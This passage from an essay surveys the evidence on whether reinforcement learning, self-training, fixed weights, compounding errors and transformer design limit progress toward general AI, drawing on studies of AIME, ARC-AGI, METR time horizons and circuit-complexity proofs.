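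Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the gain more precisely. They tested a base model and its trained version on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised success at one try from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write each solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened at only about 4% of tokens, and the mixture scored 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to raise its score to 13.2%. Using the base model's own top-ranked token at the points of disagreement raised it to only 14.7%. So the base model can write almost the whole solution, but it chooses badly at a few points, and training corrects those choices.

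The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. For many strings, applying the rules one at a time would exceed that limit. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 tries. It had developed valid shortcuts that were not among the steps it had trained on, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

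Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. Again, the model learned shortcuts that it had rarely produced before this training. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and that the training problems did not require. It applied this simplification correctly on seven of nine test circuits.

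These findings conflict less than they seem to. Abdulsalam and colleagues made problems hard by making the obvious solution too long, and Yang would count a gain on such problems as finishing. Whether a valid shortcut is a new ability or a quicker way of using an old one is partly a matter of definition. Pretraining also mattered, because reinforcement learning did not reliably discover the shortcuts when the pretraining data contained the rewriting steps but rarely in long chains.

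The distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it new abilities is also less sharp than it sounds, because a model that becomes more reliable at each step can solve problems it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on the optimistic side, argues that reinforcement learning makes the model better at small sub-tasks it can already do until it can string them together. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries, so it would almost certainly fail every try in a test of 1,024 and appear unable to solve the problem. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem about once in eight tries.

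When a model has no successes to build on, a little outside help can improve its results substantially. Cai and colleagues found the problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 tries, showed it a stronger model's solutions to about twenty of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, success at 256 tries was on average 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour may appear near the edge of what the base model can do. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though nearly all of it comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

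### Whether self-training can create information

Another argument is that a model cannot improve by training on its own output, because processing data never adds information to it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give a careful version in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. If a new model trains only to predict text that an old one wrote, its loss is lowest when it copies the old model exactly, so the training does not favor any improvement over the old model.

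In practice the copy gets worse, because it learns from a finite sample. Zenil and colleagues measure a model's diversity by the chance that two random draws from it differ. In their simplest case, each generation learns only from N outputs of the one before, which multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/N. With 100 outputs per generation, expected diversity falls by half after 69 generations.

But Zenil and colleagues accept that the argument covers only closed loops. In chess, a program can generate every game it learns from, but the rules still determine who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof regardless of the model's confidence. Zenil and colleagues also no longer class frontier systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as purely statistical language models.

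The theorem behind the slogan about information is the data-processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

M is an unknown fact about the world, D is the data, B is background knowledge, and Y is what the learner works out from D and B. I measures how much one thing reveals about another. By the inequality, working on the data cannot reveal more about M than the data and background already contained. It doesn't determine how much of that information a learner with limited computing power can extract. The rules of Go settle the best move in every position, so by this measure anyone who has read them has all the information about perfect play. AlphaZero became the strongest player in the world without adding any information in this sense. The inequality therefore hardly limits learning in mathematics, programming and games. It matters more for facts about the physical world, where a learner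 may need a measurement that nobody has taken.

A checker provides feedback slowly. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and the attempt it judges may be thousands of tokens long. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits. Pretraining gives a correction at every token, which is one reason developers do it first.

The quality of the checker matters too. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degenerated. When an outside checker removed the bad ones each time, the digits became sharper and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simpler model, that repeated retraining eventually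 moves the model's estimate to the checker's own estimate. If the checker is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The checker, rather than the training text, then limits how much the model can improve, and a poor checker can set that limit low.

### Where rewards are clear

Deep Dish grants that AlphaZero is superhuman but doubts that its method will produce a general agent. AlphaZero could play itself a vast number of times, and it always knew who had won. "Almost nothing in real life looks like this!" The blogger expects reinforcement learning to produce excellent tools for well-specified jobs and no general intelligence that can tackle any problem. As evidence, Deep Dish cites the finding of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, that agents do worse on messier tasks. (Deep Dish adds that their performance on messy tasks is also improving.)

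This seems right about where progress comes fastest, and progress in mathematics has been very fast. FrontierMath is the research institute Epoch AI's set of difficult problems with known answers. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Errors affected 42% of the whole collection, so Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in that tier. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

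Solving a problem with a known answer shows skill, but it doesn't show whether a model can make discoveries. Deep Dish raises the Dwarkesh question, named after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why models that have absorbed so much human knowledge have not connected any of it into a discovery. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and that the result is new and interesting. The other manuscripts have no such check, and OpenAI says that they could contain errors, so they should count only as claims until mathematicians check them. If a modest share of the checked results are new,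 a model has made discoveries in mathematics, which answers the Dwarkesh question for that field.

Answers are harder to find when no program can check them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have appeared since. But Deep Dish's objection predicts that agents would do better at the engineering than at the research, because a test can show whether code runs, but deciding whether an experiment supports an interesting conclusion takes judgement.

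How far this limit extends depends on whether developers can train on rewards that are only roughly right. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, a 2026 paper, lists two kinds of self-training that succeed, one using strict checkers and the other using what it calls soft but stable references. Yi and colleagues' theorem suggests that training on a soft reference works until the model is about as good as the reference. That could still be enough for a lot of office work, but it would be a weak basis for producing another Virginia Woolf, the test Deep Dish proposes for models that judge one another's writing.

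### Learning on the job

A second argument against current systems would apply even if reinforcement learning added a great deal. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills quickly, and a deployed model with fixed weights cannot do that.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave this view its standard form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much each task differs from what it has already met. Simplified a good deal, his formula averages the following over all the tasks on which the system reaches the required level of skill:

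difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Two chess players of equal strength can differ greatly on this measure if one needed a thousand games to reach that strength and the other a hundred million. Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a task by using enough data, so we can infer little about its intelligence from that skill unless we know how much data it needed.

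Machines learn from experience much less efficiently than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first studied human games and then needed some 60,000 years' worth of play against itself to reach the top league. A top human player who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so even on that extreme assumption AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Critics add that jobs keep changing, and that although workers adapt, a model that needs thousands of times more experience may never get enough before the rules change again.

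The comparison with AlphaStar isn't quite fair, because a person comes to StarCraft with a brain shaped by evolution and years of dealing with objects, maps and opponents. Needing more data also doesn't always mean needing more time. DeepMind fitted those 60,000 years into weeks by running many games at once. Developers can't do that when experience comes only from the physical world or from other people, and the critics' argument is much stronger in those cases. For a language model, though, the useful comparison begins after pretraining. The developer pays for pretraining once, and an employer cares how much data the finished model needs to learn a new job.

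Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might work on the same principles as the brain, argues that imitation cannot give a model the ability to keep learning. Suppose a language model is trained on the complete record of a chess program that starts with random moves and becomes a master over millions of games. To predict the program's moves in its next million games, the model would have to work out what the program will learn from them. This in effect means running the program's learning algorithm, with all its updates, inside a network whose own weights stay fixed. Learning how players at each level tend to play is much easier. The model could then imitate the program at any stage in the record, but it would not keep improving beyond the last recorded game.

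I think this argument is sound about long stretches of learning by pure imitation, 

but it leaves other routes open. One is the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The model computes each probability from all the tokens before it, so its behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Given the rules of a card game invented that morning and a few sample hands, a good model can play it. Developers can also train this ability directly, by putting a model in unfamiliar situations and rewarding it only for how well it does by the end. That is reinforcement learning, so Byrnes's point about imitation doesn't apply to it.

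An agent can also use external memory, writing down what it has learned and reading its notes the next day. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as which test always fails on Mondays. They work less well for skills that people learn through practice and can't put into words, and the context window eventually fills up. Developers can also retrain a model on what its users have taught it, so its weights are fixed only until the next update. Tests can partly settle whether all this amounts to learning on the job.

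### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns new skills. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

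ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to learning on the job. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of them. These are the foundation's figures for AI systems on games that it keeps from the public:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
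|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model each new screen and carries out the model's moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so its score of 62.7% is the one to compare with earlier scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) stresses that the two scores date from the same day and do not show progress over time. The foundation says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

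Developers may have trained their models on similar games between March and September, which by Chollet's definition would count as experience and lower the credit the models deserve. But the particular games were new to the models, and a model that can learn nothing after training should not be able to work out their rules. The 37-point gap between the harnesses is also relevant to the argument about fixed weights, because better handling of the context produced it. So fixed weights do not prevent a system from learning something new on tasks as short as these games. The games don't test whether it could keep improving at a job for a year, as an employer would expect a person to.

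## Whether small errors accumulate over long tasks

A year-long job also gives a system far more chances to go wrong than a short game does. LeCun thinks this dooms language models, because their errors accumulate as they write. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of his argument to a position paper from 2022. ("Autoregressive" refers to writing token by token.)

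Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. After one token the answer is still right with probability 1 − e, after two with probability (1 − e)², and after n tokens with probability

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens about 0.7%. The chance halves every ln 2/e tokens, or about every 693 tokens here. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage with the same chance of being right, and an agent that works for a day may write hundreds of thousands of tokens.

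The algebra is correct. Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error.

### Dropping the assumptions

Letting the error rate vary within an answer barely changes the chance that the answer has no errors, which depends mainly on the sum of the error rates at all its tokens. If 40 hard tokens out of 1,000 each have a 2.5% risk of error and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1% and the answer is right 36% of the time.

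Variation between tasks matters much more. Suppose the error rate is 0.01% on half of all tasks and 0.19% on the other half, which again averages 0.1%. The model then gets 53% of 1,000-token answers right, and 30% of 5,000-token answers instead of 0.7%. Nearly all of the correct 5,000-token answers are on the easier tasks.

The share of long answers that contain no errors also depends on whether errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average. If errors come in bursts of ten, because one misreading leads to nine more mistakes, there is an average of one burst for every ten answers, and about 90% of answers contain no errors.

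The assumption that errors are permanent has the largest effect. Take a system that is either on track or off track. At each step it leaves the track with probability e, and if it is off, it gets back on with probability r, perhaps by noticing that it miscopied a number. If it starts on track, its chance of being on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second term soon approaches zero. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, the chance settles at 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, and stays there no matter how long the task is. With the same error rate, LeCun's formula gives about 0.004% after 1,000 steps. Miranda proposes testing a model of this kind against LeCun's formula but reports no results.

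The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a supporter of LeCun who argues that language models should be bad at recovering from their own mistakes. In the supporter's example, a model analysing a chess game writes that the queen was captured when she is still on the board. The text is now unlike anything in a chess book. The model's training data contains few examples of how to continue after such a mistake, so it continues as if the queen were gone and drifts further from a correct analysis. Fixing this would require an enormous collection of the model's own mistakes with corrections, which the supporter thinks nobody will ever assemble.

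Reinforcement learning partly produces that collection automatically, because it strengthens the corrections in attempts that went wrong and then recovered. The supporter restricts the argument to systems that learn only by imitation. Another commenter replies that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

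Another version of the supporter's argument doesn't depend on mistakes. If the model's distribution differs at all from that of human writing, a typical passage of n tokens from the model is less probable as human writing than a typical human passage, by a factor of roughly exp(−nτ), where τ is a positive number that grows with the difference. But improbable text isn't necessarily wrong, since that depends on whether each step makes sense given what came before. A typical Hemingway novel makes sense, even though it would be extremely improbable as the work of Jane Austen.

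Some errors can't be undone, though, especially when a model acts as an agent and does things like send emails. If one error in a hundred is irreversible in the example above, the system's chance of avoiding all such errors halves about every 7,300 steps. That is about a hundred times longer than the 69 steps it would take if every error were fatal, but the decline is exponential again. LeCun's formula therefore does apply to irreversible errors, and e should be the rate of those errors alone.

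### What checking can do

Engineers can also lower the error rate by having a model attempt each step several times. If three independent attempts each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.000298

With an error rate of about 0.03% per step, the system can take about 2,300 steps, instead of 69, before its chance of a flawless run falls to one half. It also costs three times as much to run.

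The gain is much smaller if the attempts tend to fail on the same steps. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps that the model gets wrong every time because it misunderstands something. Voting among three attempts removes nearly all the other errors, but the majority is still wrong on about 0.5% of steps. The system then manages only about 137 steps, and raising the number of attempts from three to a hundred would barely help.

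A checker that works differently from the model, such as a suite of tests, can catch errors of this kind. If it detects 90% of wrong steps and the model tries again whenever a step fails, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.1%. If the model always gets a step wrong, the checker can't supply the right answer, but it can stop the system from building on the wrong one. A checker helps only when the step has a result it can check.

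### Towers and running sums

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested pairs of models, one that used a long chain of thought and one that didn't, on puzzles they made steadily harder. The plain models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. On the hardest, both kinds had an accuracy of zero. The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models did well with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

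The title suggests that the models were not really reasoning. But each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, since D disks take at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. A model that understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped at a constant rate, and never recovered, would do as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success, 1% error per move | Chance of success, 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
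| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero | practically zero |

A model that understands the puzzle could therefore still fall from 73% to almost nothing. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes a related objection. It argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard the problem is, and that the tests counted limits on how much a model could write as failures of reasoning. It also faults the researchers for not checking that every puzzle had a solution. These are good reasons to doubt the original paper's title. But they don't help a user who needs all 1,023 moves, and LeCun's argument hardly depends on whether the model fails from misunderstanding or from carelessness.

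In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure careless mistakes alone, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without any reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

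The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With an entirely correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the record, the worse the models did, and making the models larger did not fix this. Each mistake made the next more likely, so the models drifted as LeCun's supporter describes instead of recovering.

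However, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training directs a model toward getting the task right rather than continuing the pattern of the earlier text. The models' earlier reasoning is also left out of their input, which may help by leaving less text through which a mistake could affect later answers.

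They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed six at most. With reasoning, three models from 2025 managed more: Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 additions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers is much simpler than real work, so success at it is necessary for long tasks but far from sufficient.

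They also turn LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

Raising p, the chance of completing each step correctly, from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement appears as a gain of less than one percentage point.

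Meyerson and colleagues went much further by checking every step. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the task is the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought. The copy saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several copies proposed each move, and the system accepted a proposal once it was k votes ahead of every other. If a vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the accepted move is right with probability

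1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three votes, a wrong move gets through about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves should be free of errors about 99.9% of the time. The system completed the whole task without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Errors were not fully independent even here. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, so they discarded any answer over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

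Voting on each step separately is essential. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over whole answers barely lengthened the tasks their models could complete, and Meyerson and colleagues' formulas show why. With a 1% error rate per move, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves instead of single moves would cost more than ten thousand times as much, because two copies of the model would rarely produce the same correct block.

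The result disproves the claim that a small error rate puts a fixed limit on how long a task language models can complete. But the researchers supplied the strategy and knew in advance what counted as a step, and a short computer program could have solved the puzzle. In research or business, someone first has to work out what the steps are, and each step may depend on more of the history than fits in a short prompt. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately did not address the problem of finding good steps.

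### The half-life of an agent

Researchers mostly rely on METR for evidence about less artificial work. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human working time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent takes.

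In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P = 2^(−t/T)

and T is the agent's half-life. Success is 80% when t = T × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% one. The 99% horizon should be about one sixty-ninth of it, or less than nine minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

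The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant hazard rate would produce. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. A constant hazard rate would have put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

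So the agents succeed less often on short tasks, and more often on long ones, than a constant hazard rate predicts. Ord accepted this in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, in which a number k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's values for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and his value for humans is about 0.37. A human with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

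Even a k of 0.6, which implies a ratio of about 0.15, doesn't account for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord expected the model to have a lower k than other agents, but Hamilton's estimate for it was about the same as theirs. This puzzled Ord, who suggests there may be too little data on any single model.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. A falling hazard would suggest this, and the reason might be that the early steps are where the agent can misunderstand the task. But whenever the 80% horizon on this type of curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could have come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with different rates for different tasks. The same effect appeared in the earlier example with easier and harder tasks, where most of the long successes came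 from the easier half.

Tasks seem to differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the agent's 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Retrying long tasks therefore helps less, because many of the failures happen on tasks that the agent fails every time. Accumulating slips are also not the whole explanation, since random slips alone would rarely produce such consistent outcomes.

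Zhao uses repeated runs to study how the hazard changes within a task, and found no clear sign that it falls for any model. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the analysis pointed to a rising hazard, as LeCun's supporter would expect, but on the newer suite the result depended on how METR had estimated the human times. The analysis also rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Even a rising hazard could simply mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

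### The latest horizons

The horizons have lengthened quickly. METR gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort them. The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. Ord reports that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

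METR also warns against treating an 8-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of someone's job. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and the people it times are new to the task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

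METR revised its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

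OpenAI's internal results are also less impressive than the benchmark results. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These figures imply a 50% horizon of around three hours or less for this work. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers know their projects and METR's testers don't, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

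However, LeCun's formula fits OpenAI's figures poorly. If agents complete 46% of tasks that last about three hours, a constant hazard rate predicts that they will complete 21% of tasks that last about six hours, but OpenAI reports 35%. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code to run and serve finished models.

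## Mathematical proofs of what language models cannot do

LeCun's formula needs a measured error rate. Other researchers have tried to show by proof, rather than measurement, that language models cannot do some tasks. They reason from the design of a language model, or from what it takes to learn or compute something.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes every position at the same time, using the results of the layer below. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers. A task in which every step depends on the one before can therefore require more consecutive steps than the network can perform before producing a token.

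Computer scientists make this precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns one or more bits into a single bit, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the class TC0 as the problems that circuits of NOT, AND, OR and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. TC0 is a weak class, but it includes adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers.

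Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that numbers are stored with about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input in tokens. Such proofs usually replace each part of a layer with a small circuit that does the same job. Attention, which lets each position collect information from the others, averages up to n numbers, and this takes majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, joining the small circuits gives a circuit of fixed depth. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is practical, so storing the numbers more precisely would not remove the limit in practice.

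This implies a limit only if TC0 leaves out some problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly. Most theorists believe it leaves out many, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations in one pass, or always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal trace this weakness to parallelism, which made transformers successful by letting developers train them on so much text. Any equally parallel design will probably have a similar limit.

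He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit on a task equivalent to a shell game. Five cups hide five different coins. Each move rearranges the cups in one of 60 ways, and the player has to say which of 60 possible arrangements results. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. The researchers trained small transformers to track the arrangement in a single pass, and counted how many moves each could follow before losing track:

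| Layers | Moves followed |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

A four-layer model that wrote down the arrangement after every move was always right, even with 128 moves, the most tested. With filler in place of these notes, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models that wrote down only some of the arrangements also did no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't explain this last result, because one pass is enough to combine a few moves. Those models probably failed to learn something that their design allowed.

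### Looking up two facts at once

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and then the professions of n women, and asks for the profession of John's mother. A person would find that John's mother is Helen and then look up Helen's profession. In a single transformer layer, the position that holds "John" collects information from both lists at the same time. It can't pick out Helen's profession, because Helen hasn't yet been identified as John's mother. To be sure of the answer, it would have to collect the whole list of professions.

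The theorem comes from counting bits. A list of n entries, each with n possible values, takes n log₂ n bits to describe. A layer has H attention heads, the units that do the collecting, and each returns d numbers of p bits plus one number for scaling. The layer can therefore bring back at most H(d + 1)p bits about the list. If that is too few, two different lists must produce the same bits, and the layer will answer some question about one of them wrongly. Let R be the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. Over random lists and questions, the chance of a wrong answer is then at least

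R / (3n log₂ n)

A layer with about the dimensions of GPT-3's (96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number) can retrieve up to 198,144 bits. The limit applies above about 14,400 people. With 100,000 people, the layer must be wrong at least 29% of the time.

But this theorem covers only one layer, and large models have dozens. With two layers, the first can find Helen and the second can look her up. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models share the weakness, but haven't proved it. They also accept that a model could get round the limit by writing "John's mother is Helen" before it answers, though they prove that a single layer must write far more tokens when the question chains many such look-ups together. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer argument to state-space models, an alternative to the transformer.

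### Hard in the worst case, hard in the typical case

Most theorems of this kind are worst-case results. They show that no circuit in the class is right on every input, but they don't rule out one that is right on almost every input. For example, if the task is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a dense random network of streets, a program that always answers "yes" is hardly ever wrong, because nearly any two points are connected.

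He and his colleagues therefore grade tasks by how well a single pass can do on them. On some tasks it can get arbitrarily close to perfect without reaching it. On others it must fail on at least a fixed share of inputs, and on the hardest it can do no better than guess. If the standard conjecture holds, the shell game is among the hardest, because any sequence of moves can be converted into one that looks random. The player can add a random rearrangement after each move, undo it just before the next, and merge these additions with the moves on either side. Every move then looks random, but the coins end up where they would have been, except for one last rearrangement that the player can undo. A method that reliably solved random sequences would therefore solve every sequence.

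Few everyday tasks have such a convenient structure, and theorists usually don't know how hard the typical instance is. Even a correct worst-case proof may have little practical effect. Peng and colleagues mention a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that transformers can't tell whether a sentence contains an even number of negations. That limit seems to matter only for unrealistically long inputs, and other researchers have since built transformers that do the task reliably in practice.

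Real mathematics problems are somewhere in between. When He and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of Qwen3-32B with filler, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell by 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, four models still solved between 13% and 33% without their chains of thought. These results show that the models rely heavily on what they write, but a single pass might still be able to solve the remaining problems. Nobody knows how much step-by-step work those problems require, and models that learned to answer after a chain of thought may do badly without one for other reasons.

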